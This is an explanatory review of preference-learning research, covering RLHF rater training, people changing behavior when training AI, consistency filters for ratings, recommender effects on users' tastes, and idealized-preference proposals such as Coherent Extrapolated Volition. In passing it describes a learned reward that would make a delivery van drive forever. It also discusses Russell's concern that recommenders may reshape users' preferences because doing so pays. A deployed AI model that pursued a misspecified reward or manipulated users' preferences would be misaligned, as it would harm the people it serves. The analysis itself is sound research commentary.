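The researchers had taught everyone the true rewards, so they could check whether closer conformity was useful. They fitted a reward function to each group's choices, worked out the best way to drive according to that function, and scored that driving by the true rewards. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. They repeated this on many subsets of the data and compared the groups by looking at the curves.

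Teaching partial return raised the match with the model from 53.7% to 75.5%, but the reward functions learned from these choices performed comparatively poorly because different reward functions can produce the same choices. If both paths last three moves, adding 2 to the reward for every move adds 6 to both totals, so the choice between them stays the same. The data therefore fit a reward of −1 per move and a reward of +1 per move equally well. With +1 per move, the van does best by driving around forever and never making its delivery.

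Comparisons in which one path ends early can help identify the extra reward, because it then affects the two totals differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early, and the learned reward functions improved. But they used the true rewards to choose the preferred path in each comparison. A company that didn't know those rewards would instead have to show real raters more pairs of this kind.

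However, the partial-return model produced reward functions that performed well when fitted to the choices of people who had learned the regret rule. The model did better with data that violated its assumption than with data that matched it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned how good each move was as a decision, which can be enough to drive well, but they leave this to future work.

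Conformity and usefulness also diverged in the space game, where regret training left raters' match with the preference model unchanged, yet the learned reward functions improved. With only ten people in each group, this could easily be chance. The paper concludes that all the training interventions produced better-aligned reward functions, which contradicts its result for partial return.

In ordinary RLHF, nobody has a true reward function to check the learned one against. A company that trained its raters in the partial-return rule would see their answers fit its model much better and would reasonably take that as progress. It could discover the problem only if the trained system behaved in an obviously wrong way, such as a van never arriving, and someone was watching.

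### Whether only the expression changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they seek to change only how people turn their preferences into answers, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments only weakly test whether the training leaves preferences unchanged. The rewards were the rules of a game that participants had just learned, so participants had little reason to want anything other than what the instructions specified. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's own preferences before and after the training.

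Each model fitted the choices of the group trained to follow it better than those of the other groups. This rules out another explanation, that the interventions simply taught people the rewards more thoroughly, because then one group's choices should have fitted both models best. But this is evidence about what people understood, and it doesn't show whether training in a real task would change what they wanted.

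In a survey after the experiment, the researchers reminded trainees of the rule and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Regret trainees averaged 6.3, but partial-return trainees averaged 4.2, barely above the midpoint. The partial-return trainees had followed a rule they only partly accepted. This supports the claim that their own views survived the training, but it also means many of the recorded "preferences" were not their own.

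The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. The partial-return trainees had to say which path had the highest score so far, and the regret trainees had to say which had the highest possible final score. People can answer these arithmetic questions correctly whatever they prefer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the wording, which raised the match with partial return by about ten points even without training. Asking trainees and controls the same question would have separated the effect of training from the effect of wording.

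The researchers also selected their participants by removing and replacing anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path ending in a sheep to one that did not. They excluded 19 of 49 people in the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. In the teaching experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 19 from the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Screening for comprehension is sensible, but the results apply only to people who passed, and the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. The statistical tests also probably overstate how certain the effects are, because they treat hundreds of choices as independent when only ten people made them.

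A stronger test would measure people's choices before training and again in a setting where the lesson no longer applied. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* uses this design. Participants decided whether to accept splits of money from a series of strangers, went through a learning phase, and then judged splits from new strangers. As the title indicates, people can acquire an aversion to unequal splits by learning someone else's preferences. So a company can't assume that teaching raters what to reject will affect only the answers they give at work.

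### People who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers without being told to, just because they know an AI will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject splits they consider unfair.

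In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 people did, but the two groups responded to higher offers in about the same way. Rejecting an offer cost little, because the bonus was 5% of a participant's earnings from one randomly chosen round, or 30 cents at most. A second experiment found the same change in behavior when only other people would face the trained AI, so personal gain can't fully explain it.

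Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* and tested whether the change lasted. They invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one earlier still behaved as they had while training it. The researchers concluded that the behavior had become a habit.

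This persistence makes it harder to separate people's preferences from how they express them. Someone who rejects a low offer in order to teach an AI is answering strategically, and should stop when there is no AI to teach. The behavior continued anyway, so a company would be wrong to treat the later answers as an uninfluenced baseline. People might have formed a habit that would fade, or they might have come to care more about fairness. Another round of the same game couldn't easily distinguish these explanations.

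It is also uncertain why participants changed their behavior. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may instead have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on whether the change is an intuitive response to social norms or a deliberate attempt to gain from the training.

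The first experiment also shows how such a change could look like greater consistency. The size of the offer had a stronger effect on the choices of people who were training an AI. A preference learner using the logit rule would fit the same model whether they cared more about the amount or chose more carefully. Raters in RLHF usually know that they are training a model, so a company may never see how they would have answered if they hadn't known.

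### Four kinds of answer

Instead of changing how raters answer, a company can keep only the answers that look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether an answer reflects a preference at all before adding it to the training data. They distinguish four kinds of answer, with these examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses:

| Kind of answer | Example of one person's scores for the same response | Proposed treatment |
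|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
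| Genuine preference, in this case an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | Use it for training |

Their four consistency tests help tell these apart. Low consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. Sensitivity to the order of the two responses suggests raters are putting in too little effort. Someone who contradicts their answers to related questions may have no settled position.

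In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Tests can find inconsistent answers, but people have to decide what the inconsistency means. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical response at least 15 points differently on two occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. To do so, they judged whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, which is largely why they classified all 18 cases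 involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. The study covered only inconsistent answers, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent ones.

### Filtering for consistency

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme. They then divided this by how much the person's ratings varied in random, same-sized groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within themes as in random groups.

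This ratio doesn't measure whether raters repeat their answers. Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts at 70 each, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are trivial and others serious. Both might give the same scores a week later, but by this ratio the first counts as perfectly consistent and the second as much less so, even though the second may have read the prompts more carefully.

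The steadier half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave average harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the other half. The paper elsewhere presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less steady half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, if the halves are equal in size and every rater counts equally.

The researchers then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix with these counts omits the total number of prompts, so it doesn't show how the paper calculated that filtering flipped 18.6% of labels. It also doesn't report how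 many labels would flip after dropping a random half of the raters, which would show how much of the effect was due to consistency.

The result still matters because a company that used such a filter would get steadier data and a stricter standard of harm, and might wrongly take the steadiness as evidence that the stricter standard was correct. The simulated news site became more predictable in a similar way when most types of reader stopped visiting, although here the company would choose which raters stayed.

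A company couldn't easily predict whom the filter would remove, because age, politics, education and the other traits in the data explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The raters also didn't divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one, so any cutoff would be partly arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

### Consistency as a sign of a real preference

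Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as a sign that an answer reflects a genuine preference, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that a short training session can raise people's agreement with a chosen rule. Their partial-return trainees would probably pass most of the four tests. Anyone who applies a fixed rule should give the same answer a week later, give the same answer whichever path appears first, and treat similar pairs alike. They might fail the rewording test if the new question asked which path they preferred instead of which had the higher score.

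Some of the remedies that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend are a form of rater training. To reduce constructed preferences, they suggest giving raters explicit priorities, such as valuing accuracy above fluency. To stop raters from interpreting "helpful" in different ways, they suggest detailed scoring guides with examples. Raters who follow such guidance should become more consistent, but a later consistency test would partly measure how well they had learned the guide. A company may want this, since clear standards are useful. But the resulting reward model would reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the guide, so the company should not present it as a measurement of what raters wanted.

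A rater who consistently misreads a word such as "helpful" will also pass a consistency check. To catch this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups of people, and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments. They describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer.

Even "necessary" may be too strong for weak preferences. The paper accepts that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a real but weak preference that may be worth training on. If each choice is independent, this person will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but even 20 would often be too few to tell these two raters apart. The coin-tosser would match on 13 or more items about 13%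 of the time, and someone with these weak preferences would match on ten or fewer about 18% of the time.

People can also change their minds for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions that included six repeated comparisons. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them, and excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks. These precautions make carelessness a less likely explanation for a changed answer. But someone who thought about the problem between sessions might still answer differently, and a filter that required identical answers would penalize them for it.

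Ghafouri and colleagues argue that companies should use the tests despite these limits. Collecting more ratings won't cancel out errors that lean in one direction, and in PluriHarms the less consistent raters tended to see less harm. Designers could give a reward model extra parameters for each rater's noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single measure of noise wouldn't distinguish the two. The simplest test, repeating some of the questions, is cheap. Repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Each repeat should come at least 20 items after the original so that raters don't simply remember their earlier answer.

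A company could also ask trained raters the question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked at the end of their experiment: how often did you agree with the rule we taught you? The answers would depend on raters' honesty and self-knowledge. But in the delivery game, the two trained groups answered differently even though both had followed their rules about 75% of the time.

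## Whether deployed feeds and shops make people more predictable

Russell's claim concerns services that billions of people already use, so simulations can't settle it. Zach Freitas-Groff, whose 2021 post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* doubted that current systems do what Russell describes, took the claim to be about what people want when their information and surroundings stay the same. That is hard to test, because a feed constantly gives people new information. The evidence bears on four separate questions:

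- Do recommendations change what people consume?
- Do they change what people want afterwards?
- Do they make people easier to predict?
- Does the system do this because it pays?

### What people consume

Recommendations change consumption. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, which showed personalized recommendations to 95% of customers and popular products to the other 5%. Personalization led people to search and click more, and made them more likely to buy.

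*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a two-week experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For roughly half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised podcast streams per person by 28.90%. The increase came from more people starting to listen, since those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

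People can change what they consume without any change in taste. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models people who learn an item's value only by consuming it, so a recommendation works by changing what they expect of the item. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor and co-authors test this with a field experiment on MovieLens. They varied which films the site recommended to the same member and asked what members expected of films they hadn't seen. This helps separate the effect of making someone aware of a film from the effect of giving them information about it.

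People's choices also depend on the options they are offered. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a copy of YouTube's interface, filled with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers picked the next from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and in conservatives' choices by 12. Picking at random would have raised it by about 12 points, so the difference in options alone could account for the change.

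### What lasts after the feed changes

Across four experiments with 8,883 people, Liu and colleagues found that the recommendations had no substantial effect on viewers' political attitudes. The few significant shifts were small, such as 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The opening video sometimes moved moderates by two or three times that much. The fourth experiment compared video sequences of constant extremity with sequences that grew more extreme.

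Viewers in the first three experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using a feed. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. They also cite an experiment by Haroon and co-authors on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

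Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found changes in opinion. In 2023 they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one with posts from accounts the users followed. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

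| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people toward more conservative views of policy and current events, but turning it off didn't move them back. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

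Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed. The researchers found that the share of posts by conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

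This is good evidence that a feed can change the information someone later sees, but weaker evidence that it changes what they want. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that its effects persist by comparing newly exposed people with those who had already been using it. They adjusted for demographic differences but acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways the survey missed, because people had to actively choose the chronological feed.

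The Spotify researchers tracked listeners for about eleven weeks after their experiment. The effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalized suggestions did not create lasting tastes, although exposure was often shorter because Spotify hid the row as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. In late May, Spotify gave everyone the personalized version, so later comparisons are weak evidence of what happens when personalization stops.

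A recommender can also preserve an effect that would otherwise fade. If Luo and colleagues are right about the sleep-reminder campaign, the system kept recommending celebrity videos afterwards because of what it had learned while the campaign ran. Someone studying only late-night viewing could mistake the effect of those recommendations for a new habit in the viewers.

How long recommendations keep reflecting a person's past behavior depends on the service. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. The researchers conclude that, since YouTube changed its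 algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have had a moderating effect, if anything. Because bots have no tastes, the experiment could measure what YouTube recommends but not whether its recommendations change what people like.

### Narrower habits and better forecasts

Holtz and colleagues also measured how widely each person's listening spread across 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. They used Shannon entropy, which is zero when all streams fall into one category and rises as the streams spread out. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization, and differences between listeners were 5.96% larger.

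Some of the fall in individual diversity may have come from people listening less. Personalization raised the number of listeners by 36.33% but total streams by only 28.90%, so the average listener streamed about 5% less and had fewer chances to cover several categories. Entropy could also have fallen if people streamed podcasts with fewer category labels. The researchers estimated a similar fall among people who would have listened under either system, so a change in who listened is a less likely explanation.

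Predictability doesn't depend only on how diverse someone's choices are. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) gives the example of a person who visits many websites equally often but always in the same order. The entropy of their visit frequencies is close to its maximum, yet their next visit is easy to guess. The paper therefore uses a compression algorithm to find repeated sequences in browsing records and estimates how accurate the best possible forecast would be.

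Predictability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Holtz and colleagues describe four people who each consume a different item, then all switch to consuming A and B. If they divide their consumption equally between the two, the best forecasts change as follows:

| | Forecaster knows each person's history | Forecaster knows only overall popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Each person consumes a different item | 100% correct | 25% correct |
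| Everyone consumes A and B equally | 50% correct | 50% correct |

Each person's consumption has become more varied, but the group's has become less varied. This makes people harder to predict for a company with detailed personal records, but easier for a shop that knows only its bestsellers. The opposite happened in the Spotify experiment, which would tend to make prediction easier for a company with personal records. Holtz and colleagues contrast that result with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual diversity the same or higher and reduced diversity across the group.

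Both patterns can occur with the same type of recommender. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Simulated people took a set share of their items from a recommender and chose the rest themselves. With the Amazon data, greater use of recommendations often made individuals' purchases slightly more varied but concentrated overall demand on fewer products. For one recommender, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.71 when people used no recommendations to 0.95 when they relied on them completely. With the Last.fm data, individual listening became much more varied, while overall concentration changed less.

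Over time, however, each simulated person's consumption narrowed, regardless of how much of it came from the recommender. This happened even when people ignored recommendations completely, so their own habits must have been enough to cause it. When choosing for themselves, they drew 40% of the items they considered from their own past favorites and another 40% from the most popular items. Barlacchi and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to feedback between people and the recommender.

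A company that sees its users' interests narrow can't assume that its recommender is responsible. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) tracked 1,037 people who had joined a news service in May. Their average entropy across groups of related articles fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in July. The paper suggests that recommendation rankings contributed, but it has no comparison group. New readers may have settled into habits, or the news may have changed.

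A 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and co-authors found that the films members saw became slightly less diverse over time. As Rystrøm notes, the decline was smaller among members who followed the recommendations. If the recommendations were causing the decline, one would expect it to be larger in that group, although people who follow recommendations may differ in other ways from those who don't.

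### How hard it is to change one's reading

Rystrøm's own study of Amazon book ratings came closer to Russell's concern, because Barrier-to-Exit is meant to capture how hard it is to show the system a change of taste. Suppose a reader's normal range for thrillers stays between 10 and 30, and the reader's weighted ratings total 32, 24, 18, 12 and 8 in successive periods. The barrier is the sum of the totals within that range, 24 + 18 + 12 = 54. If the reader went straight from 32 to 8, no total would fall within the range, and the study would not count the change.

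The 43% rise over two decades describes gradual losses of interest among very active reviewers. Rystrøm kept only people with more than 20 ratings, which left about 350,000 reviewers who had written roughly 30% of the ratings. Only about one in seven of these reviewers had changed in the way the measure requires. The sample excludes occasional reviewers and people who buy books without reviewing them.

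Even for these reviewers, a higher barrier doesn't prove that they became more predictable. A slow decline in someone's interest in thrillers might be easy to forecast, and a reader who never leaves the normal range might still choose unpredictably within it. Rystrøm recommends measures that cover all users and allow comparisons between commercial and non-commercial systems.

### Users who teach the algorithm

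People also change their behavior deliberately to influence what a recommender shows them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and used it to test this with 750 people. Participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Those who heard that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it relied on listening time.

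The researchers controlled the recommendations, so differences in the songs can't explain this. They also told only half of the participants to expect personalized recommendations at the end, and that half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants reported trying to influence real recommenders. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

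Someone who likes every jazz song and skips every pop song may look very consistent, but may only be trying to get more jazz. A platform that treats this behavior as a direct record of taste may misjudge both what people want and how predictable they are. If the platform changes its algorithm, the person may behave differently even though their taste in music hasn't changed.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models how much foresight this takes. In the model, people decide deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse controls how long they stay. One item is tempting and holds people longer, while the other is more rewarding. The algorithm favors the tempting item because it maximizes engagement. If other users' behavior supports that choice strongly enough, someone can get the rewarding item only by refusing the tempting one, which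 means giving up some enjoyment now. This is worthwhile only if the person plans over more than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

steps, where r_b is the reward from the better item and r_a the reward from the tempting one. If these are 10 and 8, the person must look more than five steps ahead. If they are 10 and 9.5, the threshold is 20 steps, because the eventual benefit is smaller. People who don't look far enough ahead open everything and keep getting the tempting item.

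Shirali then adds a button that users can press, with a little effort, to tell the algorithm they don't want an item. If the tempting item holds people twice as long and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the threshold falls from five steps to 3.5. The button helps because people can send the signal without completely giving up the tempting item.

In the model, predictability is also a poor guide to whether a recommender serves someone well. Without the button, far-sighted people always refuse the tempting item and always open the better one, while short-sighted people always open both. Both groups are perfectly predictable, but only the far-sighted people get what they want. With the button, far-sighted people open the tempting item almost half the time it appears, which makes them harder to predict even though they are better off. Shirali assumes that people know what rewards them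 and that the algorithm has access to their strategies, so real users may find it harder to benefit in this way.

### Whether predictability pays

*Predictability of Complex Systems* describes research in which highly predictable customers were significantly more likely to buy. But regular customers may be both easier to predict and more interested in buying, so this doesn't show that making someone more predictable would increase sales. Anderson and co-authors found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This evidence is also observational, but it suggests that narrowing people's tastes could cost a company money.

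In the Spotify experiment, the system calculated its recommendations from data collected before the experiment and didn't update them, so it couldn't have learned to narrow these people's listening by observing that this increased streams. If personalization did narrow their listening, that was a side effect of predicting which podcasts they would follow.

X's algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues couldn't observe why it favored conservative posts. Those posts might have attracted more engagement, and the researchers note that the effects also depend on the platform owner's preferences. The change in opinion didn't necessarily make people more predictable. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 80.4% of those who stayed on it did not call the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 74.8% of those who switched to the algorithm,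 so guessing that answer for everyone would be right less often for those who switched. This is only one question, and a forecaster who knew more about each person might have found those who switched easier to predict.

Some of Freitas-Groff's doubts look weaker now than in 2021, because the X experiment shows that a deployed algorithm can change political opinions. But the experiment doesn't meet the standard of holding information constant, because the algorithm changed which posts people read. His argument that matching people's existing tastes offers easier gains fits the Spotify results well. His main doubt, about whether current systems profit by making people's preferences more predictable, still stands.

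### An experiment that would measure predictability

Xu and colleagues remark that researchers have done very little work on the predictability of recommender systems. They also describe shopping records in which people were less predictable over short periods than over long ones, so a fair comparison would have to cover the same length of time for everyone. An experiment designed to test Russell's claim could work like this:

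1. Researchers record people's choices from fixed menus and repeat some of the questions to measure consistency.
2. They randomly assign people to a personalized feed or an unpersonalized one for several months.
3. Everyone then spends several weeks on the same neutral feed, using new accounts. This washout period prevents followed accounts and the recommender's memory from carrying over.
4. Everyone chooses from fixed menus again, and the researchers repeat some questions.
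5. An independent forecaster, trained without the platform's predictions and with equal amounts of data from each group, tries to predict the choices.

The researchers would need to follow up people who quit the service, because a feed that drove unpredictable people away could otherwise appear to make people more predictable. The menus should also include subjects the feed rarely showed. If forecasts improved only for familiar subjects, people might have learned more about those subjects without their preferences becoming more predictable in general.

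No published study appears to have combined random exposure, a washout and an independent forecaster. The closest ones each have some of these features:

| Study | Random exposure | Measurement after exposure | Independent forecast of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but everyone later got personalized recommendations | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes | No true washout | No |
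| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Immediately after viewing | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but the recommender kept what it had learned | No |
| *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* | No | No | Estimates the limit of forecast accuracy |

The experiment would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point rise in accuracy at the usual level of significance. This assumes that each person makes 50 final choices, that the forecaster gets about 70% right, and that its accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues recruited more people than that without X's cooperation. Keeping people on an assigned feed for months, and then away from their usual accounts, would probably be harder than recruiting enough of them.

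Researchers would also need the platform's help to learn whether a system makes people more predictable because doing so brings more clicks. They could compare a recommender that counts only immediate clicks with one that also counts later clicks, using the same catalog and starting data for both. If only the second system made people more predictable, and it got more clicks as a result, that would be strong evidence for Russell's explanation. If both made people equally more predictable, the change would more likely be a side effect of personalization.

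## Idealized preferences: coherence found or coherence made

Some researchers want AI systems to serve people's idealized preferences, meaning what they would want with better information, more reflection or fewer inconsistencies. This could protect someone whose choices reflect a mistake, a passing mood or the influence of a feed. It also requires a procedure for inferring these idealized preferences from people's actual ones, and that procedure may create some of the consistency it seems to uncover.

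### Extrapolated wishes and corrected choices

The best-known proposal of this kind for a very powerful AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. The AI would work out what humanity would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

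"Coherent" therefore refers mainly to agreement among people. Yudkowsky calls inconsistency within one person "muddle", as when someone will complain whether or not they get a banana. He uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could end in several different places. If there is too much of either, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

The essay also requires more agreement for steering people toward a particular future than for preventing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Yudkowsky then moved these rules about agreement out of the initial design, because they could make the programmers' first choices too hard to replace.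 Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, advises against using it for anyone's first advanced AI.

Economists do something similar on a smaller scale. They usually measure welfare by how well people satisfy their own preferences, which is difficult when a person's choices contradict each other. Many behavioral economists treat the contradictions as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Both critics and supporters call this preference purification.

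Sometimes the mistake is obvious. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy companies that sell an identical product at different prices. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff because the tariffs are complicated, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less.

Other cases have no such standard. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But the theory of rational choice doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

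### The argument in five steps

The worry about idealized preferences can be set out as follows:

1. People's actual preferences are partly inconsistent and partly unformed.
2. Idealizing them removes the inconsistency.
3. Several consistent sets of preferences are compatible with where the person started.
4. The procedure helps to decide which of these sets appears.
5. The consistency of the result is therefore no evidence that the person had it before.

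*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) makes a closely related argument about economics. Thoma grants that rational people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but denies that economists can therefore measure people's welfare as if they already did, since a requirement to settle on some consistent ranking doesn't determine which one.

One of Thoma's examples is the Allais paradox. Many people would take a guaranteed €250 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of €1.25 billion, an 89% chance of €250 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people would take a 10% chance of €1.25 billion over an 11% chance of €250 million. Standard theory rules out this combination. People can become consistent by being bolder in the first choice or more cautious in the second, and Thoma suspects that often no fact about their psychology favors either change.

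The conclusion in step 5 is too strong for some procedures. Suppose half of all people have a settled ranking and the other half don't. If a procedure produces a consistent ranking for everyone, the chance that a given person already had a settled ranking stays at 50%. But if the procedure always succeeds with people who have a settled ranking and reports failure for 60% of those who don't, success raises that chance to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should stop when it finds too much muddle could likewise make success evidence of a settled ranking.

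That information is easy to lose if designers keep changing the definition of extrapolation. Arbital advises designers who find incoherence everywhere to reconsider their definition, since they have probably chosen a silly one. If the designers in the example can try five definitions, each with an independent 40% chance of producing a ranking where none existed, there is a 92% chance that at least one will do so. Finding a ranking then raises the probability that a settled one existed only to 52%. Arbital warns in a note that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

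### Three flats and no best one

Thoma's flat-hunting example shows how steps 3 and 4 work. Someone is choosing among three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Long | Medium |
| B | Medium | Short | Far |
| C | Small | Medium | Close |

This person compares two flats at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. A beats B because it is larger and closer to nature, and B beats C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. But C beats A because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature, so the preferences form a cycle.

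Reversing any one of these judgments gives a perfect ranking:

| Judgment reversed | Ranking, best first | Attribute that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Size |
| A over B | B, C, A | Commute |
| B over C | C, A, B | Nature |

Each repaired ranking keeps two of the three original judgments, so a rule of making the fewest changes doesn't favor any of them. Across these rankings, each flat comes first once and last once. Each repair also has a sensible justification, because it matches the ranking of the flats by a single attribute.

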